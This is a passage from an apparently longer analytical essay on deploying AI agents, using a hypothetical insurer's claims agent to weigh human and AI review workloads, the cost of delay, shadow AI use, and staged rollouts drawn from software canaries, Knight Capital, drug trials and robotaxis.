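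Romanchuk and Bondar warn that adding automatic checks can make human review worse, because busy reviewers look at the results and stop opening the file. That is plausible, but a check that stops a duplicate payment is useful even if the reviewer has stopped thinking about duplicates. The danger is greater for faults that no automatic check covers. Romanchuk and Bondar propose making someone responsible for a batch of decisions or a whole system. Nobody at the insurer can honestly sign 2,000 individual approvals a day, but a senior handler could honestly sign each week that the agent's refusals met an agreed error rate, based on a sample she had decided again herself.

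### The checker also needs checking

An AI reviewer can save staff a lot of time. Suppose it flags 90% of the agent's 40 wrong decisions a day and 5% of the 1,960 correct ones. Staff would then spend about 13 hours a day reviewing 36 real errors and 98 false alarms, and only four errors would get through.

That works if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge may make the same errors as the system it judges, for instance because both misread the same policy clause. If the AI reviewer can't detect half of the agent's errors and catches 90% of the rest, it catches 18 and misses 22. The staff's workload falls to under 12 hours, so the system looks slightly better to them.

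People can find this out by checking a random sample of the claims that the AI reviewer passed. About 0.2% of those are wrong in the first case and about 1.2% in the second. Checking 250 claims takes 25 hours and has a 95% chance of finding at least one error in the second case. The chance is about 41% in the first case, so one error is only weak evidence of the second, but several in one sample, or one almost every day, should worry the insurer. Reviewing the flagged claims and the sample together takes under 40 of the 100 hours.

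Human review can keep up in this example because people test the AI that reads everything instead of reading it all themselves. Naito objects that if nobody checks the AI checker, anyone who relies on it to approve work is certifying something nobody has reviewed. Regular sampling answers much of that objection for common, repairable errors, but it fails for rare disasters, where a person still needs to decide beforehand.

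Developers already seem to accept that AI reviewers need supervision. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of those surveyed said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid. This figure is self-reported, and the growing number of silent approvals at He and colleagues' company suggests that busy reviewers may do less than they say.

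How good the people are matters as much. *READY or Not*, whose method for choosing an oversight policy came up earlier, tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, which ask questions such as whether a patient's kidneys failed after a scan. An agent gives its answer and its confidence, and a clinician reviews the cases with low confidence. The reliability of the whole is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

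where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and h is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest.

Two agents with almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to reach 76% accuracy. The workloads differ because some agents are better at giving low confidence to their wrong answers. An insurer that compared only accuracy could choose the agent that needs about a third more human review.

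But the study assumed that reviewers were right 90% of the time (h = 90%) and did not measure their accuracy. Under that assumption, no system could exceed 90% reliability. Suppose an agent handles 70% of cases alone and gets 80% of those right. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, the whole system reaches 83% reliability. If they are right 60% of the time, it reaches only 74% and misses the 76% target. Reviewers need to be right about 67% of the time to meet the target, and the method requires organizations to calculate this threshold for themselves.

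The mammography experiment is a reason to doubt that reviewers will catch 90% of errors. An agent sends for review the cases where its suggestion is most likely to be wrong, and the radiologists did worst when the suggestion was wrong. The insurer can measure the actual rate by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 50, their true rate is probably between about 79% and 96%.

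### When the reviewers are overloaded

Even a well-designed review system will sometimes be overloaded. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and tracking how long items wait, how fast reviewers approve them and how many planted errors they catch. If the load goes over the maximum, the system should slow the agents, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers.

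Suppose the claims agent normally takes up 65 of the insurer's 100 review hours, and an agent that prepares policy renewals takes 25. A storm then raises the number of claims by half. The two agents' work now needs about 123 hours of review, and pausing renewals cuts that to 98. Some customers wait a few days for a renewal quote, but reviewers can still read the storm claims properly. If the storm doubles the number of claims, the claims alone need 130 hours, so the insurer also has to slow the claims agent or borrow staff.

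Pausing an agent helps only if its reviewers can take on the work that is waiting. Switching off the meeting-notes tool would not free anyone who can assess a flooded kitchen. Managers should agree on which agents take priority before the storm, since afterwards every department will say that its agent is essential.

Naito would cap the hours that reviewers spend and set no quota of claims. When the work exceeds the cap, the queue grows but each claim gets the same care. Customers won't like the queue, but a board can see it and decide whether to hire, whereas it can't see reviewers skimming. The cap has to come down if reviewers start missing more of the planted errors, because tired reviewers do worse work in the same hours.

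## What delay costs

An organization that holds AI back can count the claims waiting in a queue, but most of its losses are harder to count because they are things that never happened, such as claims that an AI agent would have settled the same day. It may also lose business to competitors, and its staff may turn to AI tools that it doesn't know about.

### What companies have gained so far

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues that put AI use at 69% of firms, about nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, ranging from 0.9% in Germany and Australia to 2.3% in the United States.

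These answers are better than most survey data on AI. Central banks run three of the four panels and don't pay the executives. The executives have a good record of predicting their companies' sales and employment a year ahead, but they have much less practice at predicting the effect of a new technology. They chose from five broad answers, which the researchers converted into numbers, so the 1.4% is approximate.

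Trials of single tasks have found much larger gains. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports that professionals given access to ChatGPT for short writing assignments took about 40% less time than those without it, and graders rated their work 18% higher. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers the staged introduction of an AI assistant to more than 5,000 customer support staff at one company. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

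*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports that management consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks and worked about 25% faster than those without it. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. An organization that measured only speed would have missed the drop in accuracy.

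Large gains on tasks can produce only tiny gains for firms. US employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. Suppose AI cuts the time by 40% on every task they use it for, as in the writing trial. The same work would otherwise have taken three hours, so each employee saves 1.2 hours, or 3% of a 40-hour week. Sales per employee rise by 3% only if people turn all of that time into extra sales, and some of it will go into better work, longer breaks or waiting for a colleague's approval. Demirer and colleagues found a similar loss between the code developers write and the software that reaches users.

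### Gains that start with a loss

When a company adopts a new technology, its productivity can also fall before it rises, because it first has to train people, reorganize work and clean up its data. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

The best evidence comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 to measure how intensively each plant used AI. Among plants alike in size, industry, equipment and management, those one standard deviation higher on the AI scale got 1.33% less output from the same inputs.

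A second estimate in the same study, a loss of about 44%, is far larger and easy to misquote. It covers just the plants that adopted AI only because they happened to have the skills in-house, about 3% of the sample. These plants were less digitized than average and less likely to share a site with headquarters, so they probably had poor data and little support. A company that adopts AI for a clear purpose should not expect a loss anywhere near that large.

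Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked, such as tracking performance indicators and production targets. An insurer would make the same mistake if it stopped rechecking claims once it deployed the agent.

These factories used AI such as machine vision before ChatGPT was released, so the dip may be a different size for a claims agent that the insurer rents by subscription. Evidence on generative AI is weaker. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) looks for a J-curve in US banks and dates each bank's adoption from the first quarter in which its regulatory filings mention generative AI. In the quarter before, the banks' return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points below that of comparable banks, and in the quarter of the first mention it was 0.3 points above. A bank is very unlikely to earn that much from new software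 within three months. It seems more likely that banks first mention AI when business is going well, or that they had already been using it for some time.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that software companies are now at the low point of the J-curve because they bought AI tools before investing in verification and governance. That may be right, but a J-curve can explain almost any disappointing result until it is clear whether the recovery has come. A board that accepts this explanation should ask for a date by which the gains will appear.

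### Pricing a six-month delay

Suppose AI will eventually raise a company's value added, meaning its sales minus what it pays to suppliers, by a share G. A delay of T years moves the whole curve of gains later, including any early loss. Added up over all later years, and without discounting,

cost of delay = T × G × value added per year

A delay costs a company the same total whether its gains from AI come at once, come slowly or follow early losses, as long as the final gain is the same and the delayed company follows the same path, only later. If the final gain is 1.4% of value added a year, a six-month delay costs 0.7% of one year's value added, or $7 million for a company with $1 billion in annual value added.

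| Eventual gain | Three months | Six months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8%, the rise in output that executives expect | $2m | $4m | $8m |
| 1.4%, their average expected gain in productivity | $3.5m | $7m | $14m |
| 2.3%, the US average | $5.8m | $11.5m | $23m |
| 7.5%, the figure assigned to firms that expect a large gain | $18.8m | $37.5m | $75m |

The first two rows differ because executives expect to employ 0.7% fewer people, so sales per employee rise by more than output. A company gains from both the extra output and the wages it saves. If wages are 60% of value added, these gains total about 1.2%, and a six-month delay costs $6.1 million.

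The gains that firms expect from AI vary widely. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 60% of executives expected no effect on productivity in the next three years, and their firms would lose almost nothing by delaying. The 12% who expected a gain above 5% account for about three fifths of all the expected gains. A manager should first work out which group her company belongs to, without relying on vendors, since nearly all of them will tell her to expect a large gain.

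Delay pays if it cuts the company's expected losses by more than it costs. The condition is

chance of a serious failure × size of the loss × share that the new controls would prevent > cost of delay

A $7 million delay to put in place controls that would prevent half of a possible $100 million loss is justified only if the chance of failure is above 14%. Most of the failures described earlier cost the organization far less than $100 million. But removing a 1.4% chance of a loss like Zillow's, at $500 million or more, would justify the same delay. This calculation leaves out customers' losses unless the company chooses to include them.

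Preparation could also offset much of the cost of delay by reducing the early dip. Suppose the company would lose 1.33% of its value added in the first year, as the factories did, and that six months of preparation would halve the loss. Preparation would then save about $6.7 million, which nearly covers the cost of the delay even if it prevents no accidents. The factory study doesn't show that preparation would have this effect. But if much of the dip comes from companies dropping sound practices in a hurry, a manager who uses the time to protect those practices can reasonably expect to avoid some of the loss.

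### Why $7 million may be too little

The executives gave their forecasts between November 2025 and January 2026, and AI has improved quickly since then. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They find that the longest task AI can complete in half of its attempts doubles in length about every 3.6 months. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

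On that trend, the length of task that models can finish half the time has grown nearly sevenfold in the ten months since the survey ended. If a company paused for six months today, that length would grow from 27 hours to about 86 hours, or two working weeks, during the pause. Agents that can take over a whole process are worth more than agents that speed up one step, so the eventual gain could be several times what executives expected. At a gain of 5%, a six-month delay would cost the same company $25 million.

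A later survey of 734 senior finance executives at US companies, by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues in *AI, productivity, and work*, found higher expectations. The changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI imply productivity gains of about 0.6% in 2025 and an expected gain of about 1.8% in 2026. Finance and high-skill services did best, with gains above 2%. Executives reported even larger gains when asked about productivity directly, so either some gains have yet to reach revenue or executives are overrating them.

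There are good reasons not to multiply the $7 million by seven. METR's headline trend comes mostly from software tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a customer ignored a leak for a year is probably closer to those tasks than to fixing a bug. A 50% success rate is also too low for paying claims without review.

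Work inside companies is also messier than a benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's data give tasks 33 times as long as those AI completes in practice at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. If real work followed the same trend with a lag, a 33-fold gap would put it about 18 months behind. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the lag would be growing. A lag postpones the gains but doesn't show that they will be small.

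Some economists expect much less. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise US productivity by at most about 0.55% over ten years. Acemoglu said in October 2026 that agents had come sooner than he expected, but companies were still slow to adopt AI in production. His estimate is an average across the whole economy, including firms that hardly use AI, so it is not a forecast for any one company.

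Stronger models also increase the risks of adopting AI before an organization can oversee it. An agent that works for two weeks without help can do more damage than one that works for an hour, and its work takes longer to review. Faster progress is therefore a reason to compare the gains and risks again every few months.

### What the insurer's customers lose by waiting

The company-wide figure is too broad for a decision about one agent. The insurer can use its own records to estimate what it would lose by delaying its claims agent, and it should also count the effect of slower claims on its customers.

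Suppose the agent would settle 1,000 claims a day. Deciding a claim by hand takes half an hour and costs $20 in wages. Over six months, or 125 working days, the agent would decide 125,000 claims and save up to $2.5 million. Suppose also that the average claim is worth $4,000, and that customers now wait two weeks for money the agent would pay in a day. A customer who borrows $4,000 at 20% a year for the extra 13 days pays about $28 in interest. If every customer borrows, the interest comes to $3.6 million, and a six-month delay costs the insurer and its customers up to $6.1 million together.

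The insurer has to weigh this against the harm the agent would do without proper oversight. The relevant harm comes only from the agent's additional errors, since staff also refuse valid claims by mistake. The 125,000 claims are worth $500 million. If the agent wrongly refused an additional 1.2% or so of them, customers would lose $6.1 million that the insurer owed them, which would equal the cost of delay. Above that rate, waiting would be better.

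The 1.2% threshold depends on the assumptions. If only one customer in three has to borrow, waiting costs less, and the threshold falls to about 0.7%. Some customers who are wrongly refused will complain and receive their money, which raises the threshold. Others will lose far more than $4,000 by going without a kitchen for months, which lowers it.

The insurer could delay only the claims the agent would refuse. Suppose those are 15% of the 125,000. If the agent paid the rest at once and passed every intended refusal to a person, the delay would cost around $0.9 million, and nearly all of the wrongful refusals would disappear. Overpayments would remain, but the insurer would bear those itself. On these numbers, a full delay is hard to justify unless the agent also makes expensive mistakes when it pays.

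### Whether latecomers fall behind

Managers often say they can't wait because their competitors won't. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, tested how much beliefs about competitors drive companies' plans. In a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms, they asked each firm to estimate how many similar firms used AI and robotics. They then told a random half the true figures, so any later difference in plans between the two groups should come from that information.

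UCLA Anderson Review's *What Sparks Tech Adoption?* reports that firms guessed about 25 percentage points too low on average, and 93% underestimated at least one of the two technologies. Among firms that learned the true figures, 44.3% planned to use robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The firms whose guesses had been furthest off responded most.

A firm's plans for robotics rise by an estimated 0.735 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in the share of competitors it expects to adopt. If every firm reacted to every other this way, an initial rise of one point would cause a further rise of 0.735, then 0.54, and so on, for a total of about 3.8 points. Because each firm is partly responding to the others, adoption could spread well beyond what the technology's merits justify.

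For AI, the information made no significant difference, although the researchers can't rule out a modest one. Roughly half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase, and their guesses about AI had been closer to the truth. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark* adds that robots are a proven technology in Italian factories, so a rival's use of them is a clear signal that they are profitable, while a rival's use of AI may be only an experiment.

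The experiment measured firms' plans, and nobody checked whether the firms carried them out. It also can't show whether the firms that held back suffered for it. It does suggest that news of a competitor's AI project is poor evidence that the project works, and that managers don't take it as evidence of that when they plan calmly. A head of claims who wants to launch because a rival has launched should find out what the rival's agent is allowed to do.

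*The Tragedy of Productivity* argues in general terms that a firm may be unable to give up even modest savings from AI once its competitors have them, because a difference in growth rates adds up over time. But the size of the difference matters. Suppose wages and profits make up a quarter of an insurer's premiums, and a rival's AI raises its value added by 1.4%. The rival could then cut the price of a $1,000 policy by $3.50. Few customers would switch for that, though some might switch to have claims paid within the hour.

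The argument about growth rates is also weaker than it looks for a six-month delay, which makes a company late but doesn't by itself slow its later improvement. A rival that improves by one percentage point more every year will be about 10% ahead after ten years. A six-month delay would lead to a widening gap like that only if early experience made later improvement faster, for example because staff who have worked with one agent learn the next one more quickly.

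Studies of past adoption give some support to both sides. McElheran and colleagues found that firms that used more AI increased their employment by 0.8% over four years, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, heavier AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity. These figures include only businesses that survived the early losses, so they overstate what a firm could expect when it decides to adopt.

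A study of Chinese listed companies from 2000 to 2023 points to the middle. He and Li (2026), in *“First-mover” or “Fast-follower”?*, measured how quickly each company adopted AI and compared it with two measures of competitive advantage. One was return on investment. The other was the Lerner index, which is the share of a product's price that exceeds the cost of making one more unit. They found an inverted U, meaning that advantage first rises with the pace of adoption and then falls. A regression of this kind usually fits an equation such as

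advantage = a + b × pace − c × pace²

which reaches its highest point when the pace is b / (2c). Faster adoption helps a slow company up to that point and harms it beyond it.

The peak comes earlier for companies that use AI more intensively. The curve is flatter for companies with more IT specialists among their top executives or better existing digital systems, so choosing the wrong pace harms them less. That fits the idea that preparation determines how fast a company can safely adopt AI, but oversight is only a small part of what He and Li measured.

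Their method compares each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies, such as a strong brand, but not temporary ones. A company may spend the money from a very good year on AI, and its fast adoption will then look like a cause of its success. Most of the period also came before generative AI, when a company usually had to build its own system. Baslandze and colleagues find that companies now spend most of their AI money on subscriptions, services and training (65% at smaller firms and 54% at large ones), so a company that starts late can rent the same model as its competitors on its first day.

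Renting a model doesn't give a firm the skill to use it, but some of that skill can move between firms. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) examines how knowledge of AI spreads as employees change jobs. An insurer that adopts AI late could hire someone who has run a claims agent elsewhere, although one person can't replace a team that knows the insurer's own policies and customers.

How much an organization loses by delaying adoption depends more on whether it can catch up later than on anything else in the calculation. Nobody seems to have published a causal study that follows late adopters of generative AI to see whether they catch up. Consultancies offer forecasts instead, such as BCG's illustrative curves.

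Suppose the gain rises steadily from zero to 1.4% over three years. A company that starts six months late and stays six months behind throughout loses the full $7 million. If it catches up as soon as it starts, it loses only the gains of the first six months, about $0.6 million, because the gain is still small then. Most companies would probably fall somewhere in between. A late company will lose less if it spends the delay training staff and preparing its data than if it only holds meetings.

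### When staff don't wait

The insurer's employees can open a chatbot on their phones whatever the board decides. In the OneTrust survey, 33% of respondents said they had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes did not come quickly enough, and 96% said governance had slowed or complicated an AI initiative. EconoTimes reports that the survey, conducted in June and July 2026, covered 1,200 senior decision-makers at organizations with annual revenue of at least $100 million.

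OneTrust sells software that speeds up governance, so it has a commercial interest in both results. The 33% is also the share of managers who had noticed such behavior, and the explanation for it is their own. Some of those employees might have used their favorite chatbot even if an approved one had been ready. But managers can't see use that staff hide well, so the true share of organizations with unapproved use is probably higher.

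*Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same survey that governance slows agents more often than other kinds of AI. Even so, 40% of respondents said their organizations encourage staff to use agents while the controls are still developing, compared with 47% whose organizations encourage it with controls in place. Staff in the 40% group may reasonably conclude that the rules are negotiable.

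Outright bans don't stop everyone either. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two thirds of office workers admit to secretly using AI tools their employer has banned, and that some have given public tools confidential data. Nobody can say how much the bans reduced use without knowing how many workers used the tools beforehand.

Samsung's ban on generative AI tools is one of the best known. In spring 2023, its semiconductor business let engineers use ChatGPT, and within weeks Korean media reported that staff had pasted in source code and the contents of an internal meeting. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks in one of its largest divisions. Samsung also asked staff not to enter company information into these tools on their own devices. It described the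 ban as temporary while it prepared a secure way to use them.

That November, Samsung presented its own AI model, Gauss, for internal use. A year later, it said that about 60% of the software developers in its consumer devices division were using the coding assistant built on it. Samsung therefore had an approved tool that people wanted about half a year after the ban. It has published nothing on how many employees used ChatGPT on their own phones before then, so it isn't publicly known whether leaks stopped or continued where Samsung couldn't see them.

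A simple calculation shows when a ban makes things worse. Let s be the share of users who carry on in secret, and m the risk of secret use compared with open use. The ban lowers the total risk only if

s × m < 1

Suppose 100 employees use a chatbot openly, and 40 of them continue on private accounts after a ban. If each of the 40 is now three times as risky, because the company has no logs or contract with the provider and employees who break the rule don't report mistakes, total risk rises by 20%. The ban reduces risk only if fewer than a third continue. Now suppose the company instead offers an approved chatbot that halves the risk per user, and only ten people use private accounts while the other 90 use the approved one. Total risk falls by 25%.

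Nobody has measured the multiplier m, which is the weak point here. If employees were already using private accounts before the ban, secrecy adds little risk, so m is close to one and almost any ban reduces risk. A ban is most likely to backfire at a company where staff had been open about using AI and managers could have helped them use it safely.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 leaders commissioned by the software company AvePoint, found that the share of organizations unable to determine whether staff use unapproved AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. For unapproved agents, the share was 21.1%. AvePoint sells tools for this problem, and some of the rise may reflect respondents becoming more realistic about what they can see. The board of a company in this position can't tell whether a ban on AI has worked.

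The insurer can estimate how many employees use unapproved tools with a survey that protects the people who answer. Each employee secretly flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" came from the coin, but the insurer can still estimate the overall share. If 60% of 400 employees answer "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other 10 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff use unapproved tools, give or take ten points. Repeating the survey a few months after a pause begins would show whether the pause was driving people towards such tools.

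Pausing the claims agent need not push employees into shadow AI. An employee can use a private chatbot to summarize a customer's letter, but she can't give it the power to pay claims. Employees turn to shadow AI for everyday tasks that AI makes easier, so the insurer could reduce the temptation by giving its claims handlers an approved assistant with logging this month, however long the agent has to wait. The risk is that the same committee reviews both requests and spends as long on the assistant as on the agent.

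## What staged rollouts in other fields show

A committee can release the claims agent in steps instead of holding it back for months or releasing it all at once. Software companies, drug makers, robotaxi operators and banks have all used staged releases, and their records show which kinds of harm the steps prevent.

### Canary releases and error budgets

Software companies often give a new version of a service to a small share of users first, which engineers call a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes sending, for example, 5% of requests to the new version and the rest to the old one, then comparing how often each fails. If the new version fails much more often, the company stops the release and returns everyone to the old one. If the failure rates are similar, it gives the new version to more users.

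Google gives the example of a faulty software version that fails 20% of the requests it handles. Releasing it to everyone would make 20% of all requests fail, but a canary release to 5% of traffic would limit failures to 1%.

The comparison can easily mislead. A canary that handles only a few requests shows little when users ask for many different things, and one that runs at a quiet hour won't reveal faults that appear only under heavy load. Google also considers it risky to compare a service before and after a change, since something else may have changed too. The insurer would face the same problems if it gave its agent the 50 simplest claims each day, or compared claims from March with those from a stormy January. It would do better to pick the 50 claims at random and compare them with the claims staff decided that week.

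Google combines canaries with an error budget, which ties the pace of releases to reliability. Managers choose a target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget. A Google speaker explains in Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* that this allows 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers may release new versions while some of the budget is left. Once they have used it up, releases stop until the service meets its target again.

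Google's *Embracing Risk* explains why the company wanted a numerical error budget, a limit on how unreliable a service can be. Google judged developers on speed and reliability engineers on stability, so decisions about risk could depend on who negotiated better. With a budget, developers who have nearly used it up ask for more testing themselves, because they don't want to delay their own launch. The reliability target stays below 100% because users can't tell the difference. Someone on a phone that works 99% of the time won't notice whether a website works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time.

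A canary release, which goes to a small share of users first, makes the error budget last longer. If everyone had a version that fails 20% of requests, it would use up a 43-minute budget in about three and a half hours. With a 5% canary, it would take three days, which is long enough for somebody to notice.

Thurgood's (2018) *Example Error Budget Policy* sets rules for a fictional game service. If the service has overspent its error budget in the previous four weeks, the team halts every change except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. Any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written investigation, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so the halt removes their main cause.

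Practice can be looser. Google lets a team that has trouble launching choose a lower target. In an example from Google Cloud, an outage pushes a service over its 30-day budget but doesn't block releases, because the engineers may judge that kind of fault rare enough or already under control. That may be sensible, but it makes the budget's effect depend on the people applying it. Google notes that the method works only if the reliability team has the authority to stop a launch. Any slowdown is also meant to be temporary, giving teams time to improve testing and rollback so that they can later release safely at the original speed (Google Cloud, 2018).

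Suppose the insurer sets a monthly budget of wrong decisions on 1% of claims. At 2,000 claims a day and 20 working days a month, that allows 400 wrong decisions. An agent that gets 2% wrong makes 40 a day and uses up the budget in ten days. Google would then stop changing the service, but the agent would keep making 40 mistakes a day even if nothing changed, so the insurer also has to give it fewer claims.

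Google's monitoring also records every failed request automatically, which the insurer can't do for wrong refusals. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. Google contrasts a contacts program that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. The second failure would justify taking the whole service down. The insurer could keep a budget for small overpayments but should stop the agent if it wrongly refuses even one claim for a burned-down house.

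### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost a fortune in under an hour, had also installed its software in stages. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Starting on July 27, 2012, Knight spent several days copying new code to the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked his work. That server still held an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and it never tested the function again. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

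On the morning of August 1, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting the system, so it went on trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left the old function in place there too and made things worse.

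The stages did little because they covered only copying the code to the servers. The New York Stock Exchange program it was written for began on August 1, so the code received no real orders for that program until every server was supposed to be ready. A canary release would have first sent a few of these orders through the code and compared the inputs with the outputs.

Even a small trial can cause large losses. Two hundred and twelve orders would be a modest pilot for a firm that handled about a tenth of US share trading, but each became nearly 19,000 trades. An AI agent can multiply its actions in the same way. A cap of 50 claims a day limits the damage only if the payment system also limits the number of payments the agent can make on each claim and the total it can pay out.

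Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If they built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second, too fast for a person watching a screen to stop it, but not for an automatic stop.

An error budget in minutes would also have understated the seriousness of this failure, because 45 minutes is only two minutes over the monthly allowance for a 99.9% target. Budgets that count time or errors suit services whose failures all cost roughly the same. A firm that trades or pays money needs a budget in dollars as well.

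Ten months before the August failure, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used leftover test data in the live market. The company fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send out wrong orders, so it drew too narrow a lesson from a relatively cheap mistake. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty for the August failure, which was small next to the loss the failure caused.

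### Drug trials

Drug makers test a new medicine in three phases before they can sell it. In Phase 1, they usually give it to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to as many as a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, normally assigned at random. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether to approve the medicine and can require more studies after approval.

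Researchers choose the measure of success before a large drug trial starts, so they can't pick a flattering one later. In many trials, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping if the drug is harming patients or has almost no chance of working.

Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail to win approval. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an analysis of 7,455 development programs from 2006 to 2015, in which 30.7% of the drugs that entered phase 2 went on to phase 3 and 9.6% of those that entered phase 1 won approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warns that industry databases can give a biased picture and, using a much larger sample, puts the overall approval rate at about 14%.

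Drugs also fail late in testing. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 phase 3 trials in which 54% of the drugs failed, and 57% of those failures were because the drug didn't work well enough. So about three in ten of the drugs reached the largest and most expensive stage before anyone learned they weren't effective enough. Their earlier good results in a few hundred people had been luck, or hadn't carried over to a larger group.

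Managers can compare these numbers with the results of their own pilots. If an insurer has run fifteen AI pilots and launched all fifteen, either it chose extremely well or its pilots couldn't fail. Some medical candidates fail because so little is known about a new molecule, so the insurer needn't expect to reject two thirds of its candidates, as medicine does, but it should expect to reject some.

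Slow drug approval also harms patients, but they are hard to identify because nobody knows whom an unapproved drug would have saved. The best natural test began in 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and approvals became much faster. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster access had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit on the harm, they counted the years of life lost to every drug of that period later withdrawn for safety reasons. The total was 56,000 years, or 40 percent of their low estimate of the benefit.

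The FDA sped up its reviews mainly by hiring more people to read the evidence, and companies still had to run the trials. The insurer can likewise hire reviewers to shorten its queue without lowering its standard.

The insurer can also copy the random comparison and the measure fixed in advance. It can't copy the pace, because a drug takes roughly a decade to go through every stage and a vendor may replace an AI model within months. Trial patients also know about the experiment and agree to it, while customers whose claims go to the agent in its first week usually haven't agreed. The insurer could at least tell those customers about the agent and let them ask for a person.

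### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo brought driverless taxis to San Francisco at about the same time, but only Waymo survived. Cruise belonged to General Motors, and Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had Cruise halve its fleet there. Cruise kept launching or testing in Houston, Dallas, Miami and other cities. On October 2, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information.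 Cruise stopped driverless rides nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Waymo expanded more slowly, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then beginning limited service in Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reports.

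Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though that figure is based on few miles. A company that had judged its cars by Phoenix alone would have expected too much in San Francisco, which is a good reason to make each city a separate stage of the rollout.

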